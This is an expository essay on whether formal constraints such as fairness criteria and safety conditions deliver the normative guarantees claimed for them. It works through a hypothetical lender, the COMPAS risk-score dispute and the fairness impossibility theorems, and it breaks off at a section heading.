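# When formal constraints in alignment and fairness proposals deliver the normative guarantees claimed for them

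## From a mathematical property to a promise about the world

AI developers and regulators often express fairness or safety as a condition that someone can check by calculation. A bank may require its lending software to approve two groups of applicants at nearly the same rate. A laboratory may limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point, and a software engineer may prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. Each of these is a formal constraint, meaning a mathematically stated condition that a system is proved, trained or required to satisfy.

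People almost always want such a condition as a means to something else. The bank wants to tell its customers that it treats them fairly, and the engineer wants to tell a hospital that its equipment is safe. These are normative guarantees, promises that something people value, such as fairness, safety or human control, is secure. In the 1980s, when the US Defense Department was funding research on proofs that programs are correct, people were already arguing about how far a constraint supports a guarantee. The arguments returned in the late 2010s, after computer scientists had begun to write fairness into learning algorithms as a mathematical requirement.

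The running example is an invented lender with two groups of applicants, A and B. Its software keeps their approval rates, *a* and *b*, within two percentage points of each other, so the constraint is |*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.02. The rates were 60 and 59 percent on last year's applications. On this basis, the lender promises equal treatment.

### Why a theorem is not enough

Two gaps separate the inequality from the promise, and one is between mathematics and the world. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrated this gap with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof that the program was correct would not have helped. Programmers write software in terms of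 a model of the problem, and a correctness proof relates the program to that model. It does not show whether the model fits the world, and Smith could find no theory of that fit. The paper also describes a traffic light triggered by a metal detector under the road. Its designers modelled traffic as cars, so a cyclist whose bicycle contains too little iron may wait a long time for the light to change.

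The lender's one-point gap is likewise a property of a file of last year's applications, and it holds for customers only if the file accurately represents them.

The other gap separates what is the case from what ought to be. Hume's Law is the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, and philosophers still dispute it. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell proves a restricted version. The proof starts from a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal. "It ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every ideal world, and "it may be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in at least one. A sentence is normative if changing which worlds count as ideal, while keeping all other facts the same, can turn it from true to false.

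Russell's theorem is that non-normative premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion stays true under every change of ideals in every model where the premises are true. If this exception does not apply, then there is a model where the premises are true and a change of ideals makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are non-normative. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

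The lender's case falls under the theorem. The approval gap is one point whatever anyone regards as ideal, while the claim that the lender may decide loans in this way depends on the ideals. The theorem's exception allows some mathematical results to support normative conclusions. If something is impossible, nobody is obliged to do it, and that inference is valid in Russell's logic. A proof that no risk score can meet two fairness criteria at once would therefore release a lender from any duty to meet both. That conclusion is normative, but it only removes a duty and gives applicants no assurance.

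Russell's logic contains only "ought" and "may", so it applies to a word like "fair" only to the extent that calling a decision fair commits the speaker to a view about what the lender ought to do or may do. A philosopher who rejects Hume's Law would still have to show that a moral conclusion follows from this particular fact, a small difference in approval rates.

### The four premises

Inferring a promise from a constraint therefore requires further premises, stated or not. The division into four premises below is provisional and comes from no single source, though each premise has its own literature.

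The modelling premise is the claim that the assumptions of the proof or test hold where people use the system. The lender measured its gap on last year's applicants and assumed that this year's would resemble them. In spring it starts to take applications through a shopping website. Many of the new applicants in group B are young people with short credit histories, and the software refuses most of them. The approval rate for B falls to 48 percent while the rate for A stays at 60, so the promise fails even though last year's calculation was correct.

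The measurement premise is the claim that the quantities in the formula stand for the things they are named after. Suppose the lender does not ask applicants which group they belong to and guesses from their postcodes. The groups are equal in size, and the guess is wrong for three people in ten in each. The "group A" of the lender's records is then seven parts A to three parts B, and its "group B" is the reverse. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the recorded gap is

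(0.7*a* + 0.3*b*) − (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*) = 0.4(*a* − *b*).

A recorded gap of two points, just inside the limit, corresponds to a real gap of five.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this concern from the social sciences into computer science. Many systems rely on what the paper calls constructs, which are properties that nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness. Analysts have to infer these from a proxy, something related that they can measure. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, uses a new arrest as its proxy for a new crime, although police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. A proxy can also be wrong because of timing. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated claimants' monthly income over a rolling month that began when they applied. According to a Human Rights Watch report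 that Jacobs and Wallach cite, someone who received a monthly salary of £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result.

One way to test for such errors is to check whether a measurement stays the same when the thing measured has not changed. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which is reason enough to doubt the measure. Other tests are whether a measurement agrees with better-established measurements of the same construct, and whether it predicts what the construct should predict. Jacobs and Wallach stress that the results of such tests are always a matter of degree.

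The value premise is the claim that satisfying the property secures the value promised. Suppose this year's applicants resemble last year's and the lender knows everyone's group. In each group of 1,000 applicants, 700 would repay a loan and 300 would default. The lender reviews group A's files carefully and approves 600 people, of whom 570 repay. In group B, it approves 590 people at random. The approval rates are 60 and 59 percent, so the constraint holds. But few people would call this equal treatment, because an applicant who would repay has an 81 percent chance of getting a loan in group A and a 59 percent chance in group B.

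Better measurement cannot fix this failure, because people disagree about what equal treatment is. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting ways. In their view, researchers who seem to be arguing over how to measure fairness are often arguing over values, and the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to follow the argument.

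The boundary premise is that the property covers whatever causes the harm. Suppose the lender gives up the lottery and assesses both groups with equal care, but then charges borrowers from group B nine percent interest and equally reliable borrowers from group A six percent. Some branch staff also tell people from group B that applying is pointless, and those people never enter the calculation. The constraint governs decisions on completed applications, but the harm arises before and after those decisions.

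One could also describe the interest rates as a failure of the value premise, since equal treatment requires more than equal approval. The distinction between a value premise failure and a boundary failure is not sharp, but it affects the remedy. A lender can fix a boundary failure by extending its constraint to prices and enquiries. The lottery's constraint already covers the right decisions but imposes the wrong condition on them, so extending it would not help.

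If a premise is false, the promise loses its support but may still be true. The lender whose postcodes are unreliable may in fact treat everyone equally, though it cannot know this from its recorded gap.

### Measures of error

The approval rate alone cannot show what is wrong with the lottery. Researchers use finer measures derived from a two-by-two table. In this example, the lender is trying to predict default, and it "flags" an applicant when it refuses a loan. These are the counts for the 1,000 applicants in group A:

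| | Flagged (refused) | Not flagged (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 270 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| Would repay | 130 false positives | 570 true negatives |

"Positive" means only that the lender flagged the person.

- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here it is 300 of 1,000, or 30 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people for whom the outcome is false: 130 of 700, or 19 percent.
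- The false negative rate is the share that the lender fails to flag among people for whom the outcome is true: 30 of 300, or 10 percent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true: 270 of 400, or 67.5 percent.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is false: 130 of 400, or 32.5 percent. It and the positive predictive value always add up to 100 percent.

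The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse. Both count the same 130 people, but they divide by different totals. A reliable applicant who wants to know the chance of being wrongly refused needs the false positive rate, while a manager who wants to know what share of refusals were mistakes needs the false discovery rate.

In group B, the lottery refuses 410 people, 287 of whom would have repaid. The false positive rate is 41 percent, more than twice that of group A, and the false negative rate is 59 percent, compared with 10 percent in group A. The positive predictive value is 30 percent, the same as the base rate, because random selection carries no information about who will default.

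Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Such a system is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For example, if 40 percent of the applicants from A with a score of 7 default, so do 40 percent of the applicants from B with that score. Some authors also require the score itself to be the correct probability. When base rates differ between groups, a lender generally cannot achieve calibration and also equalize both error rates across groups.

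A real lender would have to estimate the numbers in the first column of the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. All five measures in the list depend on those numbers, and therefore on the measurement premise.

### Five abstraction traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give the best-known account of how fairness constraints fail in use. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that attributing them to a technical tool inside such a system is a mistake. Computer scientists are prone to this mistake because they are trained to value abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and setting the rest aside. They name five ways to go wrong, which they call abstraction traps. Most of their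 examples concern risk assessment before trial, where a score helps a judge decide whether to release a defendant, set bail or order detention.

The framing trap is the failure to model the entire system over which a criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. The vendor of a risk assessment tool might guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the tool only makes recommendations to the judge who decides the case. If the judge follows them only some of the time, the effective thresholds shift and the guarantee weakens. If the judge departs from them more in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee may be worth nothing. The trap is a problem for the boundary premise because the decision that hurts or helps the defendant lies outside what the vendor analysed. The vendor example is the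 paper's hypothetical, but the paper also cites field research in which judges did not follow such scores consistently.

The portability trap is the failure to see that a method designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Machine learning encourages such reuse because the same classification technique can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Fairness methods are also built for reuse, and Selbst and colleagues mention one that puts a "fair wrapper" around any classifier. Every such method rests on assumptions, for instance that the recorded data are close to the facts or that the groups are alike in the relevant respect. Selbst and colleagues are attacking the modelling premise, since these assumptions may be true in a hiring office and false in a court. They add that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

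The formalism trap concerns the value premise. It is the failure to account for the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which can be procedural, contextual and politically contestable. The paper's example is the 80 percent rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that compares an employer's selection rates across groups. Researchers turned it into a formal measure of "disparate impact". In law, the threshold is only a first step. The employer may answer that the selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff may then show that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available. Two employers with identical selection rates can therefore receive opposite verdicts. Mathematics also cannot determine which of several competing definitions to use. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up, so a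 court has reason to care about false positives above all. When an employer screens résumés, a false positive leads to a wasted interview.

New technology also changes the behaviour and values of the people around it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it, and their habits may change as the novelty wears off. Part of the COMPAS score comes from a questionnaire that asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. Defendants who see what the question is for have a reason to lie. If they do, the modelling premise that answers are honest, which was true before the system went into use, becomes false. Because a sentencing score measures how dangerous someone is, it may also lead courts to favour incapacitation over other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation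 and deterrence. The value premise then fails too, because the court no longer pursues what the designers set out to serve.

The last trap, solutionism, is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. A designer who starts with a tool and adds more context with each version never asks whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which no amount of added context is enough. In one, the meaning of fairness is contested or shifting, so the value premise has no fixed content. In the other, the social setting is too complex to model, so the modelling premise cannot be met. The trap also includes a problem outside the four premises, because a guarantee about a system does not show that the system is better than the alternatives. A risk score might deliver exactly the fairness promised for it and still be a worse choice than releasing most people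 charged with non-violent offences.

The paper shows that each kind of failure is possible and gives reasons to expect it. It does not estimate how often any of them happens, which would require looking at particular systems.

### From fairness to safety

The same year, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) extended the analysis to AI safety in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They cited the traps and observed that researchers on fairness and on catastrophic risk were reaching similar conclusions about the limits of formalising values. Their main case was Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union built a database of public arrest photographs and used Rekognition to search it for matches to members of Congress. Of the false matches, 40 percent were people of colour, a disproportionate share, and the ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for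 uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the testers had set a lower confidence threshold than it recommends for such a serious task.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Amazon described performance under the recommended settings, while the ACLU described what happens to people when a police force can choose its own settings. In terms of the four premises, Amazon's defence depends on the modelling premise that customers will use the recommended threshold, and on a boundary wide enough to include those customers. Dobbe and colleagues trace the dispute to two ideas of protection, one owed to the parties to a private contract and the other owed to the public, and hold that technical refinement cannot decide between them.

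In a fuller version, also titled *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that "safety" is vague in a way that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve. Some researchers treat the right values as an unknown fact and design machines to learn it from human behaviour. Others hold that values have no common scale and are more willing to reject a system outright. A third group thinks the meaning of "safety" depends on the community using the word. Dobbe and colleagues find each position incomplete and ask developers to keep channels for dissent open at every stage, including the option of not building the system. They also reverse the usual slogans for verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a system was built right, that is, to its specification, and validation means checking whether it was the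 right system to build.

The 2021 paper also draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson did much to shape. Its central idea is that safety emerges from the interaction of components, including people, and is not a property of any single component. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses this idea to criticize the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI safety by 96 experts. That report defined a system as AI models combined with parts such as user interfaces and content filters, which excludes the user. In Dobbe's reading, it also treated safety as the reliability of a model's outputs.

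Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system can be used to persecute people. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. The promise of safety can therefore hold even when a component violates a constraint, provided that something else in the system catches the error. Dobbe goes on to call safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, which is more than these examples support. They show that a property of a model does not by itself determine whether a system is safe, though the system's safety may still depend partly on that property.

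Safety research has also adopted the measurement premise. The survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) counts 32 papers that treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, as a matter of safety constraints. These papers typically turn social norms into sets of harmful prompts, targets for refusal and scoring rubrics. They often take the standards from existing datasets without examining whether the standards are valid or whom they represent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge other models' output, where a "safety" score is itself produced by a model.

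Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Someone may define a target well but be unable to show that a system meets it, and systems that each meet their targets may still do harm together. Großmann also argues that a harmful outcome does not prove that the system was misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside its model. Likewise, a customer's justified complaint against the lender is no evidence that the approval gap exceeded two points.

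### The objection that every proof needs abstraction

An engineer may reply to these criticisms that every proof and every test leaves things out, so if omission is a defect, no formal result about anything real is worth having.

The critics largely accept that models have to be partial. Smith insisted on this because a person or machine that tried to take account of everything could not act. Selbst and colleagues call abstraction essential to computer science and concede that a model of everyone and everything connected with a tool would lose the benefits of having a model. They propose a wider boundary that still leaves some things out. A designer should include at least one social element as well as technical ones, such as the judge's response to a score, and should state which parts of the system the fairness claim covers. Fairness research had already widened the boundary once. A conventional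 analysis of a learning algorithm takes its data as given, and researchers could not define fairness until they included the choice of data and labels in the analysis.

Widening the boundary to include the judge makes the boundary premise safer, but it makes the modelling premise more vulnerable, because the designer must assume something about how judges behave and may be wrong. The paper does not dwell on this problem. Smith had met the same difficulty in military software. Designers can avoid predicting what operators will do by specifying how the machine responds to each of their actions. But then they prove only that the machine will raise the voltage on a line, when people want to know that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real. Proposals to prove safety relative to an explicit model of the world take the opposite approach, and their proponents must defend that model.

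The other half of the answer concerns process. Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical tool is appropriate at all. They would then ask whether introducing it will change the problem it is meant to solve, whether people can contest its results, whether its assumptions fit the local setting, and whether the analysis includes the people who matter. For a pretrial score, a pilot study could test whether judges follow the recommendations instead of assuming that they do. A formal opportunity for the defence to challenge errors in the data could give the defendant some protection when the assumptions turn out to be false.

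## COMPAS: why two fairness criteria could not both hold

On May 23, 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the courtroom risk score COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the score was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Both used the same court records and largely agreed on the numbers, but they tested different fairness criteria. By the end of the year, several researchers had independently proved that no realistic score could have met both criteria.

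### One table, two readings

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the pretrial scores, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It then searched public records for new arrests within two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and ProPublica treated every score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

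| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a higher score as white defendants who did not, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have a low score than Black defendants who did.

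Northpointe looked at the last row, which shows that about six in ten people with higher scores reoffended, whether they were Black or white. This equality is called predictive parity, and Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias on this basis. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp tested calibration on the same data and, according to Bechtel's employer, the criminal justice institute CJI, found no evidence of predictive bias by race.

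ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, as the reliable loan applicant did.

The same reply stated that 45 percent of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23 percent of white ones, but those figures are the false positive rates, which measure how many of the defendants who did not reoffend were scored as higher risk. Among defendants with higher scores, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend, so the error rate on that measure was slightly higher for white defendants.

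*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates remained far apart at a cut-off of 7, which some critics said ProPublica should have used instead of a lower one. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as great after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

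### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova's main result is that predictive parity itself produces unequal error rates when base rates differ. It follows from an identity that links the base rate *p*, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV).

1. Of these, *pN* will reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are (1 − FNR) × *pN* true positives.
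2. Among flagged people, true and false positives stand in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Combining the two steps gives (1 − FNR) × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
4. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend. *N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

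The first factor is the odds of reoffending in the group, which the score's designer does not control. The second and third factors depend on the score. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both groups. The last two factors multiply to 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4. With Broward County's base rates, the false positive rate is 0.4 × 0.51/0.49, or about 42 percent, for Black defendants and 0.4 × 0.39/0.61, or about 26 percent, for white defendants.

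Counting people in the same example shows that over-prediction does not cause the difference in false positive rates. Of 1,000 Black defendants, 510 reoffend and the score flags 510, of whom 306 reoffend and 204 do not. Of 1,000 white defendants, 390 reoffend and the score flags 390, of whom 234 reoffend and 156 do not. In each group, the score flags exactly as many people as will reoffend. But it wrongly flags 204 of the 490 Black defendants who will not reoffend, compared with 156 of the 610 white defendants who will not.

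The identity explains why there was a gap in Broward County, but not why it was as large as 22 points. A designer can trade one disparity for another. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to around 70 percent. The county could instead have given up predictive parity. If the false positive rate were 30 percent and the false negative rate 40 percent in both groups, 68 percent of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 56 percent of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently by race.

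*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that the identity allows both criteria to hold in one case, when the score never produces a false positive. If a score flagged 60 percent of future reoffenders in each group and nobody else, PPV would be 100 percent and FPR would be zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. The low label would still mean different things, because 29 percent of unflagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 20 percent of unflagged white defendants. Predictive parity allows this difference because it concerns only the people whom the score flags.

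Predictive parity also differs from calibration, although the two often go together. If half of the people with a score of 5 reoffend and 80 percent of those with a score of 10 do, whatever their race, the score is calibrated at both values. But if one group's flagged members mostly have 10s and the other's mostly have 5s, the groups' PPVs will differ. The first version of Chouldechova's paper, from October 2016, treated calibration as enough for equal PPV, and the 2017 version corrects this.

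### The theorem for scores

A month before that first version appeared, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a similar conclusion about scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 percent reoffend.
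- Balance for the negative class. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof begins with calibration. A hundred people with a score of 0.3 have scores that add up to 30, and 30 of them reoffend. The same holds at every other score, so the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Let *x* be the average score of those who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Then, per head,

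(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

For each base rate this is a straight line through the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, so the point (*x*, *y*) must lie on both lines. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them satisfies the conditions. Otherwise, the lines have different slopes and meet only at (0, 1), where everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. With Broward County's base rates, a calibrated score that averaged 0.3 for non-reoffenders in both groups would have to average 0.71 for Black reoffenders and 0.53 for white reoffenders.

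The proof does not depend on where the scores come from. It applies to a judge's own probability estimates as well as to software, so abolishing COMPAS would not remove the conflict.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) calls both exceptions exceedingly rare. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would meet them, but a court could not use such a score. Developers also cannot obtain this exception by editing the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then showed near parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10 percent.

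The base rates are also an uncertain measure of reoffending because they count arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the true rates of reoffending may be closer together than 51 and 39 percent, or further apart. The theorems would still apply to a score that predicts arrests, but whether they apply to one that predicts crimes depends on the true rates, which nobody has observed.

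### From error rates to penalties

A gap in error rates harms people only through what courts do with the score. Chouldechova makes the connection with a deliberately simple policy, under which everyone with a low score receives the minimum penalty and everyone with a high score the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds that for white defendants by

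(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

Among people who do reoffend, the difference is

(maximum − minimum) × (FNR for white defendants − FNR for Black defendants).

If a high score adds ten months to a sentence, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants serve about two months more on average than white defendants, both among those who reoffend and among those who do not. If low scorers avoid jail and high scorers are jailed, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants are 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to go to jail.

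Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward County defendants using ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants received longer simulated sentences on average at every charge level except the most serious, which had too few cases to tell. The pattern was the same when the sentence rose gradually with the score instead of in two steps. Which group is harmed also depends on how the score is used. Where a high score leads to help in avoiding reoffending, as with a score that federal probation officers use, the group with more false positives gets more of the help.

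### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality on all the named measures when the outcome is yes-or-no, base rates differ between groups, and prediction is imperfect. Any one of the criteria can still be met, and false positive and false negative rates can both be equal across groups.

Approximate equality is often possible too. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) notes that the incompatibility results concern criteria that a model satisfies perfectly. In the worked example above, if FNR stays at 40 percent and PPV is 65 percent for Black defendants and 55 percent for white defendants, the false positive rates are 34 and 31 percent respectively. Allowing this ten-point difference in PPV shrinks the gap in false positive rates from sixteen points to two. Kleinberg and colleagues do prove an approximate version of their theorem, but it shows only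 that the situation must approach one of the two exceptions as the permitted violations shrink towards zero. It does not rule out tolerances that a court might consider acceptable.

A developer can also apply the criteria to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reworked the COMPAS scores so that they were calibrated for each race, while the "high" and "low" labels derived from them had equal error rates across races. By Chouldechova's identity, the labels then lack predictive parity, so this works only for a court that reads the scores.

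Weakening a criterion can also avoid the conflict. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) keep the two balance conditions but replace calibration with a requirement called Spanning, under which a group's base rate must lie between its members' lowest and highest scores. This rules out a score that rates every member of a group as riskier than the group's base rate. In one of their examples, each group has three people, of whom one reoffends in group 1 and two reoffend in group 2. In both groups, reoffenders score 2/3 and the others score 1/3. Spanning holds because the base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, lie within the range of scores, and the balance conditions hold because the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, as is the average for non-reoffenders.

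Spanning is much weaker than the condition it replaces. Any system that outputs only 0 and 1 satisfies it as long as each group contains at least one person with each label. That includes the labels with equal error rates described earlier, which were correct for about 68 percent of flagged Black defendants and 56 percent of flagged white defendants. Nielsen and Stewart present Spanning as a possible necessary condition for fairness, but not a sufficient one. Their consistency result holds, but it does not restore the assurance that a score means the same thing for everyone.

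#### An accounting identity

Three results from 2026 change the picture in other ways. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask how much disparity there must be once perfection is out of reach. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group, and show that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share.

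Miscalibration and imbalance are both weighted averages of differences between the two groups, the first of the difference in outcomes between members with the same score and the second of the difference in scores between members with the same outcome. The difference in group share is one group's share of the people who reoffend minus its share of the people who do not. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero everywhere, the budget must be zero, so either the error is zero or the base rates are equal, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

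The identity also holds for two-way labels, so it can be applied to ProPublica's table. Black defendants are 66 percent of those who reoffended and 55 percent of those who did not, and the budget is about 0.026. Unequal error rates account for 56 percent of it. The other 44 percent comes from labels that mean different things for the two groups, mostly the low label. 35 percent of Black defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. Northpointe's criterion did not cover that difference. The 56 and 44 percent shares depend on the weights in the identity and do not measure how wrong each disparity is.

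Because the budget is proportional to the squared error, a more accurate score leaves less disparity to distribute. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, these tended to reduce one kind of disparity while increasing another, and the total grew as accuracy fell. They also show that a score can sometimes be both calibrated and balanced when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and both the score and group membership depend only on whether that number is above one half. The score can then meet both criteria even though it is imprecise and the groups have different average outcomes.

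#### People who respond to the rule

Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. take people's behaviour as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing how the system is likely to classify them. Complying is harder for some people than for others, and the institution can set how much a favourable decision is worth. The institution first equalizes the error rates by adding randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the value of a favourable decision for each group until both comply equally often. The groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so predictive parity also holds.

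Suppose that complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, and that the decision is worth 2 units to everyone. People then comply if the burden of doing so is less than 1 unit. If burdens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in one group and 1 in the other, 84 percent of the first group comply and 50 percent of the second. To raise the second group's rate to 84 percent, the institution has to make the same decision worth 4 units to that group. Penn and Patty prove that when the whole distribution of burdens is higher in one group, as here, both criteria can hold only if the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In other cases equal consequences may suffice, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. The model does not fit behaviour that is fixed or already past, such as the offences in a criminal record.

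#### What a finite list of criteria can certify

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) considers a developer who responds by testing more criteria. It represents the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow along one direction and is satisfied if the result is zero. A finite list covers only finitely many directions, so a nonzero arrow can be at right angles to all of them. If the groups' data differ at all, some criterion outside the list fails, even when base rates are equal.

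The theorem's standard is very strict because any statistical difference between the groups counts as a possible violation, including differences that no one would object to. The theorem also does not determine how large the remaining difference is. On the COMPAS data, satisfying the two most informative criteria left a difference too small to measure. A developer who cares about a limited family of criteria can still certify that family with a finite list of tests, but passing those tests does not rule out failing another.

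### Promising fairness without naming a criterion

Northpointe's constraint held approximately, and its arithmetic was sound. The disagreement was over the value premise. Jacobs and Wallach treat the two criteria as expressing different understandings of group fairness. Predictive parity requires a score to mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, while error-rate balance requires the two groups to face comparable error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) suggests that the theorems may mainly reveal conflicts between flawed criteria rather than a limit on fairness itself. On either view, a vendor who has verified one criterion has not yet given a reason to call the score fair.

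If a vendor calls its score "fair" and means that all of these criteria hold exactly, it can know without testing that the claim is false when the score is imperfect and the groups have different base rates. If the vendor means only that at least one criterion holds, the claim guarantees almost nothing, because even a score that is the same for everyone has equal error rates across groups. A court told only that a score is "fair" cannot tell which claim the vendor is making, and a critic can cite a true statistic against almost any score.

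A useful promise would specify the criterion, the cut-off, the outcome and the size of the remaining gaps. For Broward County, Northpointe could have said that about six in ten defendants with scores above 4 were arrested again within two years, whatever their race. It could have added that, among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored above 4.

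## Coin tosses and a hospital score: is meeting a fairness criterion necessary or sufficient for fairness?

A vendor that names its criterion, as Northpointe could have done, still has to give the court a reason to connect that criterion with fairness. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every score that violates it is unfair. ProPublica needed a claim like this to infer bias from unequal error rates. If a criterion is sufficient, every score that meets it is fair, which a vendor has to assume when it offers a passed test as assurance of fairness. Philosophers have argued mostly about necessity, often using an imaginary game with coins. Some of the best evidence on sufficiency comes from the records of about 50,000 patients at an American hospital.

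### People, coins and rooms

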